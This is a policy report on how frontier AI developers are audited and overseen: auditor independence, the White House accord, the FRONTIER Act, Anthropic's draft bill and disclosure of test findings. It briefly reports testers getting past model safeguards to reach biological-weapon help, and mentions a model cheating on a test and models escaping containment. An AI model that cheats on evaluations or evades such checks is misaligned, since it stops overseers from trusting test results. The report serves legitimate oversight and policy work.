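The auditor also needs information that the developer has good reason to protect. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but they are still too slow to use at this scale. Anthropic and AISI have tried a secure environment that keeps each side's secrets from the other, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

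An auditor's findings can be out of date the next day. One proposal is a device that sends a small amount of agreed information out of a data centre but can't carry commands back in. It could confirm that the machines are still running the audited model and not training a new one.

### What law and voluntary standards require

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires an audit this broad. The EU's code of practice comes closest. A developer that signs it agrees to test models that pose systemic risks and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too.

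The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks are already well understood. The second is when it searched early for an evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. The first needs scrutiny because the developer makes the comparison itself, and small changes to a model can add up over several releases.

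California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and their defences against those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

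These laws also cover risks less completely than the proposed audits would. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover emotional dependence and similar harms. They judge that the EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers the last.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for third-party assessments. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators choose their own methods and measures instead of only validating the developer's. Their reports identify who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access or publication.

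METR's reviews of Anthropic do much of what AEF-1 requires, and their statements about redactions are unusually frank. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can still choose an evaluator that doesn't follow it. An evaluator could also meet the condition on disclosing publication limits by telling readers that the developer had a veto, which would leave the veto in place.

### The objection that audits certify paperwork

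Critics of auditing can cite many past failures. Accountants approved the books of Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, for example, before both collapsed in fraud. Auditors find it easiest to check whether a document exists, whether someone signed it and whether a meeting took place, and companies soon learn to produce the documents. An AI developer could have a flawless procedure for approving releases and still approve dangerous models. Worse, customers and legislators might take an audit certificate as a reason not to look further.

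Brundage and colleagues want audits to have broad goals and methods that change as the technology does, since a fixed checklist would soon be out of date and easy to game. Auditors would attack the developer's systems, as penetration testers do, and compare what staff say in interviews with the developer's policy. They could widen the inquiry when something looked wrong. The proposed overseer could check an audit by having another team repeat it with the same access.

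METR's experience supports part of this reply. In its March-to-April review, METR mostly examined a document, yet it found a miscounted answer and a survey that couldn't support the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. Reading paperwork closely can be useful if the reader understands the subject and can ask for the underlying data.

The reply works less well for AAL-1, the level the paper recommends as a minimum for everyone. An auditor who has a few weeks and relies on the company's statements will catch carelessness but not careful deception. Audits at every level also need worthwhile standards to check against, and the paper concedes that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require developers to have policies of some kind. Until that changes, a developer can make its audit easier to pass by promising less in its policies.

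## Keeping auditors independent when the developer pays

Even an honest auditor can be lenient with a developer, because the developer normally chooses the auditor, agrees what it will examine, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, calls this "second-party" auditing, whether the contractor is a large firm such as PwC or Deloitte or a small specialist. Developers usually call it third-party auditing, which makes the auditor sound more independent than it is.

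### How a client shapes the verdict

A client can most easily influence a result by limiting the scope of the audit. If a developer asks a firm to test only the filter on its public chatbot, the firm can truthfully report that the filter works without testing any other version. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake such a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

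Clients can also look for a lenient firm. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle inspections. Testing stations with more local competitors were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Stein and colleagues hope competition will improve private benchmark testing, and it may if the buyer wants an accurate answer. But a developer that wants a favourable report can choose whichever competing firm is most likely to write one.

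An auditor has more to lose by challenging a client that also pays it for consulting. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a partner who quarrelled with Enron over its accounts risked losing both. In AI, people who know how to attack a model often also know how to defend it, so a developer may well ask a security firm to help design a filter and later ask the same firm whether the filter works.

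Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR charges developers nothing for its evaluations, but it needs access to their models and records, and a developer could decline to invite it back after a harsh review. There is no sign that this has led METR to soften a review, and it was blunt about Anthropic's staff survey. But Anthropic could have vetoed that review, and nobody outside the companies knows which evaluators they decided not to invite. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has pointed out that nondisclosure agreements can also limit what outside testers tell the public.

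Critics call a weak audit that earns a company undeserved trust "audit-washing", as in the title of the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on third-party audits of algorithms, draws a similar warning from audits of companies' environmental and social claims, where conflicts of interest have lowered quality.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and an executive of Nvidia. Martinez (2026) lists the six companies, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon, in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*.

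The accord is voluntary and has four commitments. Each company is to:

- put internal controls on the risks from its models;
- have an internal team monitor those risks and deal with the ones it finds;
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the findings and the company's response.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the companies. The table lists those deadlines as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

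| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

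Oddly, these dates require a company to hire its auditor up to a month before it must have the internal standards that the auditor would presumably check. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything because, as Stan notes, auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board meeting itself is only a goal. The companies had four weeks from the announcement to hire an auditor, which favours firms they already know.

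The accord itself has larger gaps. Desai points out that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could keep its promise by hiring a team to spend months examining its records and interviewing its staff, or by paying the firm that designed its controls to review them in a fortnight.

The accord's defenders see it as a quick way to get outsiders into companies that have mostly judged their own work. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Open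 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding.

This is a reasonable case. No frontier developer had undergone a full audit by the end of 2025, and Congress could easily take years to require one. Six rival companies have now publicly made the same promise with the same deadline, so journalists can ask each of them in January whom it hired. A rough first round of audits would also give legislators something to improve on.

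Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two of the more detailed critics work in auditing. Desai, who runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management system, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality. Patrick Sullivan, a vice president at the audit firm A-LIGN, argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

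Both authors would gain from the rules they want. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* page advertises audits against ISO 42001. Entry requirements modelled on existing audit qualifications would favour such firms over a small non-profit that is good at testing models. But their complaint about undercutting matches the evidence from vehicle inspections, and the deal they are criticising will bring work to their industry even without those rules.

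### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Over two years they studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

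The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat ones.

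Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on incompetence or a few dishonest firms.

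Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. A standard deviation measures how much pollution normally varies from plant to plant, so this is a modest but real drop. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from random assignment or the repeat visits. A government that copied only the fund couldn't be sure it would work on its own.

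### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, because AI auditors aren't obviously more principled than environmental auditors, and a frontier developer is a much more valuable client than a dye factory. Gujarat also shows that a state can change how existing auditors are chosen and paid without first training new ones.

Measurement is a bigger problem. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, and another engineer can repeat the test a few weeks later. There is no comparable measure of whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and no accepted limit. Two honest teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is because one was better at drawing out its capabilities.

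Parts of an AI audit do resemble a chimney reading, though, because they answer questions that have definite answers. Two examples are whether a known jailbreak still works on the public version, and whether the list of people who can use the model without safeguards matches the access logs. Auditors could state such findings separately from their overall judgement, so that somebody else could repeat the checks.

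The other difficulty is that only six companies signed the accord, far too few for a trial like the one in Gujarat. With three developers under each system, one unusual company could account for the whole result. Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable, and METR could not simply swap clients with a firm that checks how well a company protects its model weights.

A trial could randomise auditors instead of developers. An institute could build copies of a small AI service with known faults, such as a filter that fails in one language, and hire 40 teams to audit them. Half would work for a mock client that decided whether to rehire them, and half for the institute. The difference in how many faults each group reported would be direct evidence of how dependence on a client affects AI audits. The stakes would be lower than in a real engagement, so the trial would probably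 understate the effect.

The law in Gujarat also required plants to be audited, and the regulator could punish them for what the auditors found. The accord has no such power, and a signatory can change auditors or leave. More truthful auditing might therefore give the public better information without changing developers' behaviour as much as it changed the plants'.

### Comparing the remedies

There are seven main ways to make an auditor less dependent on its client.

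| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The developer can't use fees to reward or punish | A levy on developers, who may still choose the auditor and control access |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer can't shop for a lenient firm | Delay, few firms to choose from, and a risk of political favouritism |
| Rotation | The auditor has less future income to protect | Each new team has to learn the company from the beginning |
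| Ban on consulting | The auditor doesn't mark its own work | Specialists lose income and may give up auditing |
| Public re-testing of a sample | False findings may come to light | Skilled public staff, with the same access as the auditor |
| Protected reporting | The auditor can reveal pressure or a hidden danger | Some risk to trade secrets, and staff may still fear for their careers |
| Liability | False assurance becomes expensive | Dearer insurance, vaguer reports, and firms too small to pay for a disaster |

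A common fund would be cheap for these companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing each of the six signatories once a year would cost at least $6 million. Deciding who controls the fund is harder. If the developers appoint its board, they will still be choosing their auditors, but jointly, and a firm that embarrassed one of them could lose all six as clients.

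Assignment deals with that problem and also takes the choice of firm away from the developer. A sensible version would have a public body pick from a list of competent firms after asking the developer about conflicts of interest. OpenAI could reasonably object to Scale, for example, because Meta owns a stake in it. The public body should also set the audit's scope, because deciding what the auditor examines is more useful to a developer than choosing the auditor.

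In 2021, Stanford HAI, a university institute, published an early plan of this kind by the researcher Deborah Raji. In the *Radical Proposal*, she suggested an independent board to certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits, with a regulator arranging access to companies' data. A national incident-reporting system would help decide what to audit first. Her plan addresses auditors' fear of losing access, which a fund does not, but it would need a law.

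Rotating auditors looks like a weaker safeguard for AI than for accounting. The European Union generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, while American law requires only the lead partner to change, every five years. Ten years is longer than most frontier developers have existed. Changing auditors every two or three years would suit the industry better, but each new auditor would lack the knowledge its predecessor had gained. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks and built on what it had learned in earlier reviews. Rotation also lets a developer choose a more lenient firm each time, unless someone else chooses.

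In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many consulting and other services. A complete ban would be harsh on AI security firms, which earn much of their income by helping developers improve their defences. A narrower rule would stop a firm from auditing anything it had helped design, and from selling advice to an audit client for a year or two afterwards. Even this rule would affect the big accountancy firms. EY, for instance, sells assurance and also publishes advice for directors on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026).

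**Protected reporting** costs little and could start with the contracts that companies sign this month. An auditor could insist on the right to announce when an audit begins and ends and whether the developer cut it short, and to report a serious danger to an AI security institute despite a nondisclosure agreement. The developer's own staff know the most, and California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report catastrophic risks. But those protections are for developers' employees, so an outside auditor needs protection from its contract or a new law.

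Liability works best where losses are moderate and easy to trace. A bank that bought a faulty chatbot because of a negligent audit could sue the auditor and recover its money. But an auditor that wrongly cleared a model later used to cause a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak a deterrent where the potential harm is greatest. Liability might also lead auditors to examine less and qualify every sentence. The risk of losing their reputation may not be enough to keep auditors independent either. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having a famous name and a global business to lose.

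The strongest combination is probably assignment, central payment and re-testing, since the Gujarat experiment tested these remedies together. A ban on auditing one's own designs and a right to report pressure are also worth adding because they cost little. None of these measures helps if auditors can't tell a good safeguard from a bad one.

### An institute as the re-checker

In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. For frontier AI, a government institute is well placed to check auditors' work in the same way. It already employs people who can test models, doesn't compete for audit contracts, and has some staff who can handle secret information that an audit may have involved.

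How often the institute would need to re-check audits depends on what the auditor stands to lose. In an invented example, an auditor makes $200,000 profit a year from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for five years, so $1 million is at stake. A frank report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $300,000. If the institute re-checks one audit in five and would catch a softened finding three times out of four, the auditor has a 15 percent chance of being caught. The penalty would then have to exceed $2 million to make a frank report the more profitable choice.

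If the institute instead re-checks part of every audit, and is still as likely to catch a softened finding, the necessary penalty falls to $400,000. Losing a place on the list of approved auditors could easily cost a firm that much. Gujarat's regulator had to sample from hundreds of plants, but an institute with six developers can check every audit and sample the findings within each. The auditor shouldn't know in advance which findings the institute will choose.

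Repeating a fifth of the work in six $1 million audits would cost about $1.2 million a year, if the institute worked as cheaply as the auditors. That looks manageable, at 8 percent of CAISSI's current budget and 2 percent of AISI's.

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's filter blocks requests for attack code and that only 12 employees can use the model without it. The developer would keep a frozen copy of the audited model and its filter, and the institute would try to get past the filter with its own secret prompts. The institute would also compare the 12 names with the access logs for a few random dates. It couldn't repeat an interview in the same way, because staff would have had time to prepare. For a broad judgement, such as whether a risk is "very low", a second team could read the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion.

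A different result from the institute wouldn't prove that the auditor had cheated, because the institute's hackers may be better or luckier. The direction of the errors is better evidence, as it was in Gujarat, where the false readings favoured the client by falling below the limit. If an auditor's mistakes were innocent and equally likely to help or hurt the client, five in a row would help the client only about 3 percent of the time. An institute that kept records across several audits could notice such a pattern, though with so few developers it might take years.

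The institute also has to be independent, which is a problem for CAISSI because the White House arranged the accord and wants it to succeed. The administration has already stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, so if CAISSI found a signatory's audit worthless, the public might never find out. AISI is less exposed to that pressure, but it relies on American developers for early access and has just been through a suspension. The EU's AI Office is the least dependent of the three because it can appoint experts to evaluate a model whether or not the developer agrees, though it has hardly used its powers.

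An audit contract could solve part of the access problem without a new law. The developer would agree at the start that a named institute may repeat any test in the final report, using the same model and records, and will publish whether its results matched the auditor's. A developer could refuse to sign, but it would then have to explain to its board committee, and perhaps to its insurer, why nobody else should be able to check the auditor's work.

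## Who acts on a finding, and who can stop a release

A tester who finds a serious fault in a model can usually only report it. The developer then decides whether to fix the fault, delay the model or release it anyway, even when the tester works for a government.

### From the tester's report to a decision

Suppose the AI Security Institute (AISI) finds, a week before a launch, that people can get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. The developer needs to be told first, because nobody else can repair the safeguards, and it needs the full details, including the prompts that worked. AISI says one of the main uses of outside testing is to help developers strengthen their defences against specific attacks.

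Ministers and security agencies need to know how serious the fault is, who could exploit it and whether the developer is fixing it. They can press the company and warn the people at risk, as the NCSC did after the Zero Energy test. Other governments' institutes are told next, since they can try to reproduce the result and check whether rival models have the same weakness. The public usually hears last, often after the release. This order follows from who can do something useful soonest, and no British law lays it down.

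A private evaluator's contract can forbid it to share its report with anyone but the developer. Under the White House accord, a committee of the company's board should also see an auditor's findings, but the company still decides what to do about them.

A tester measures what a model does, an adviser explains what the result means and recommends a response, and a regulator can order the response. AISI tests models and advises the British government, but no British body regulates the release of frontier models. The European Commission can do all three jobs. Combining them gets a finding quickly to someone who can order a response, though a developer may share less information with a tester that can fine it.

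### Why AISI does not declare models safe

AISI's stated reason is that the science is too young to support such a verdict. One gap is the lack of capability thresholds, meaning test results that would trigger a particular response. AISI wrote in its first year that it hoped eventually to define in advance which results would cross each threshold. Until governments and developers agree on thresholds, two people can accept the same test result but disagree about whether the model is safe.

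The decision also depends on things a tester doesn't measure. Under the main AI safety bill in the US Congress, for example, protection against catastrophe is acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A team that is good at breaking into simulated networks has no special knowledge of how a model will benefit medicine or the economy.

If a government declared a model "safe", the developer could also use that in its advertising, even after changing the model. AISI can more defensibly report what it tried, for how long, on which version and with what result.

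### Who can stop a release today

Neither AISI nor the minister it reports to has any power over a release, but they can argue with a developer and warn the public.

The American position is similar on paper. The Commerce Department's testing centre works by agreement with developers, the reviews that the president ordered in June 2026 are voluntary, and the White House task force that set the accord's deadlines cannot enforce them. In practice, the US government has already taken a frontier model off the market. The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company blocked the models for all users, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The government acted under export controls, which Congress did not design to assess model safety.

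Cato complained that the administration had given no public explanation. Anthropic tightened its safeguards to get the controls lifted, which suggests that officials were worried about misuse. But outsiders could not check whether a test result had prompted the order, or whether the new safeguards addressed that result.

The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before making a request, it can talk to the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can fine it, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

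A panel of independent scientists can also bring an outside finding to the AI Office by sending a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. But the Act does not require developers to get permission before a launch, so the Commission will often be dealing with a model that people already use. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model in the four months since these powers began. It is too early to call the powers a failure, since an evaluation and the discussions after it could easily take longer than four months.

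### A fix before release, and releases without a test

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons. CEPA reports that all of them were fixed in time, but it covers this in one sentence of an opinion article and does not say who confirmed the repairs. The case is therefore good evidence that AISI's findings reached people who acted on them, but weaker evidence about how well the repairs worked. AISI's later tests, in which it got past the safeguards of all 22 models it attacked, suggest that GPT-5 probably had other vulnerabilities.

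This finding was also easy to act on, because OpenAI could repair the safeguards and still launch the product. If testers instead find that a model is too good at hacking, the developer may have to restrict who can use it, which costs far more than repairing safeguards. Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its first Mythos model.

Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026 are the documented cases of launches without AISI's test. Opus 5.5 is the starker case because it went to the general public, not only to approved partners. The missing test did not delay either launch, and no British official had the power to require a delay.

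Findings can also arrive too late to affect a release. When AISI announced GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network, customers had been using the model for about three months. By then the warning was mainly useful to people defending networks. AISI tested the model without its cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI should have held it back.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. Its sponsors want one national set of rules instead of separate state laws, with greater duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

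The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out how a finding can lead to an order. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Simultaneous delivery would improve on current practice, in which a developer can spend weeks discussing a draft before anyone else sees it.

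The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier another seven to say whether the plan is good enough. If the verifier learns something that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report within a week.

A faster procedure applies to an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a model about to contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a verifier concludes on 1 March that a model poses such a risk:

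- By 4 March, 72 hours later, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
- On 5 March, say, the Secretary serves a provisional order suspending the model. It takes effect at once. The Secretary should first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
- By 15 March the developer can ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, which must decide within 30 days.
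- By 19 April the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.

The order could cover a model that the developer uses only internally, and copies that somebody has since modified. Violating it would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except on constitutional grounds, a developer could not challenge the order in court until it became final. The developer could therefore lose its main product for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Even then, the judge could overturn the order only on limited grounds, for example if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

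The bill could also result in too little action, because the Secretary may issue an order after a referral but does not have to. A Secretary who wanted American companies to stay ahead could choose not to issue one. State attorneys general who signed up would also receive the verifiers' reports and referrals, which would make a warning harder to conceal. They could sue a developer for breaking the verification rules but could not issue the emergency order themselves.

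### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The company then turned its ideas into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the draft's main terms, which the table compares with those of the FRONTIER Act.

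| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| When does the block begin? | When the developer receives the order | When the court grants it |
| When does a judge look at the evidence? | After the order becomes final | Before any block |
| Who can be an outside evaluator? | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
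| How soon must an evaluator report an imminent risk? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Can officials raise the standards later? | Yes, by regulation | No, only Congress can |

Both bills take their thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from California law. They would also override many state laws on frontier AI, so a weak federal law could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

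Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case to the court, separately from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

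Critics were just as unhappy about the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing rules, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The vehicle inspections described earlier are good evidence for his concern.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces, with his own replies, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws so that states could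 still set standards for evaluators.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before the company is notified, so the comparison supports stopping the model first and arguing afterwards. The developer would also choose the evaluator, so the government might have no view inside the company except through someone the developer had picked.

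Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models hard to block, but it also has more reason than most companies to fear an arbitrary order. The Commerce Department had cut off two of its models in June, and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. Hashim, a critic of the draft, thinks it reads like the work of a company that has been the target of "a capricious executive branch". He also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

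The FRONTIER Act would also offer some protection against arbitrary orders. It would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued in any other way. But an administration could avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign rivals. In June, the administration gave no public reason.

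The FRONTIER Act has the better procedure for a real emergency, because taking a week longer to stop a model could lead to many deaths, whereas a wrongful suspension of that length costs the developer some revenue. The delay matters most if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Six weeks is still too long for a suspension to last without a judge's approval. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary's order take effect at once but lapse after about ten days unless a court confirmed it.

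Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Both proposals will expire if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

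Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have shown more interest in regulating AI, but may meet resistance from the White House. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

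The next version may also change the American institute. LawAI notes that the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would have moved the centre out of NIST, put it in charge of the verifiers and given it $100 million a year. That sum is more than six times the centre's current budget. The draft would also have turned a voluntary tester into something close to a regulator, which might have made developers more guarded with it.

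### What to publish

People have little reason to trust a testing system whose results they never see. Secrecy also lets a developer ignore a finding without embarrassment, which matters when embarrassment is the only penalty. But criminals can learn how to use a jailbreak from a detailed report on it, and details of a company's methods help its competitors.

Under a long-standing compromise in software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, often allows about 90 days for a repair, and then publishes. AI testers can adopt most of this practice, with two changes. First, a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the tester should warn the other developers before publishing. Second, some findings never become safe to publish. For example, dangerous biological knowledge would still be dangerous in a published report after a developer had blocked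 the route to it in its own model.

A tester can nearly always publish some facts straight away without helping an attacker:

- which version it tested, when, and for how long;
- whether the safeguards were on;
- how serious the worst finding was, in general terms;
- whether the developer has fixed it, and whether the tester has checked the fix.

The last item matters most to a customer, and disclosing it reveals no trade secrets. A developer may have good reason to hide how its filter works, but not to hide that the filter still has a serious vulnerability.

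Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's report within 30 days, with a reason for every redaction. The Commerce Department could review redactions that officials thought too broad and see the full text on request. This arrangement is much better than letting the developer veto publication.

The rules on emergency orders require less disclosure. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which would go to Congress within three days. Users could therefore lose access to a model for up to 45 days without an official explanation. Even a one-paragraph notice naming the model and the general type of danger would help them decide whether to stop relying on its earlier work.

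### When public and private testers disagree

An institute will eventually report that a model is dangerous when a private evaluator has cleared it, or the reverse. Often the two will have tested under different conditions. One team may have tested with the safeguards off, with more computing power or on an earlier version of the model, so the first step is to compare these conditions.

Two evaluators' results can also appear to conflict by chance. Suppose an institute breaks through a safeguard in 2 of 20 attempts and a private firm fails in all 20 of its own. If the true success rate is 5 percent, a team has a 36 percent chance of failing in all 20 attempts. The two results are therefore compatible, and the developer should act on the institute's finding.

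A successful attack should normally count for more than a failed one, because an attack that works on the release version proves that the weakness exists, unless the model cheated or the test was faulty. A private firm's success therefore deserves as much attention as an institute's. If the institute is relying on classified information, it may be unable to show the firm why a result is dangerous. In that case, an official with security clearance from outside both organisations should review the evidence.

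Disagreements over judgement are harder to settle. Two teams may accept the same evidence and still differ on whether a risk is "very low". METR and Anthropic, for example, have differed over how well Anthropic's evidence supported its claims. A joint statement would probably be vague, so it is more useful for each team to publish its own conclusion and say what evidence would change its mind.

When assessors disagree about a finding, somebody has to decide before the launch which assessment to accept. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a further assessment to reproduce or validate the finding. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to choose between the experts, probably in a hurry and without technical staff. In Britain the developer would choose, and it has a financial reason to prefer the more reassuring report. If the disputed harm is severe and another week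 of testing could settle the question, the developer should wait.

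## Checking that assurance providers are competent

When two evaluators disagree about a model, it helps to know whether both are competent. Few customers can judge this themselves, so they rely on someone else to check. Accreditation bodies already check the firms that certify how companies manage their AI work, but few comparable checks exist for firms that test models for dangerous capabilities.

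### Following one certificate upward

Suppose a bank wants to buy AI hiring software, and the supplier shows the bank an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from BSI, which covers how the supplier manages its AI work. BSI's auditors examined the supplier's records and interviewed its staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, and BSI checks the supplier at least once a year.

The bank may wonder whether BSI's auditors understand AI. BSI has to meet two standards of its own, which UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires anyone who certifies management systems to be competent, impartial and consistent. That standard also applies to certifiers of factory quality systems, so ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems.

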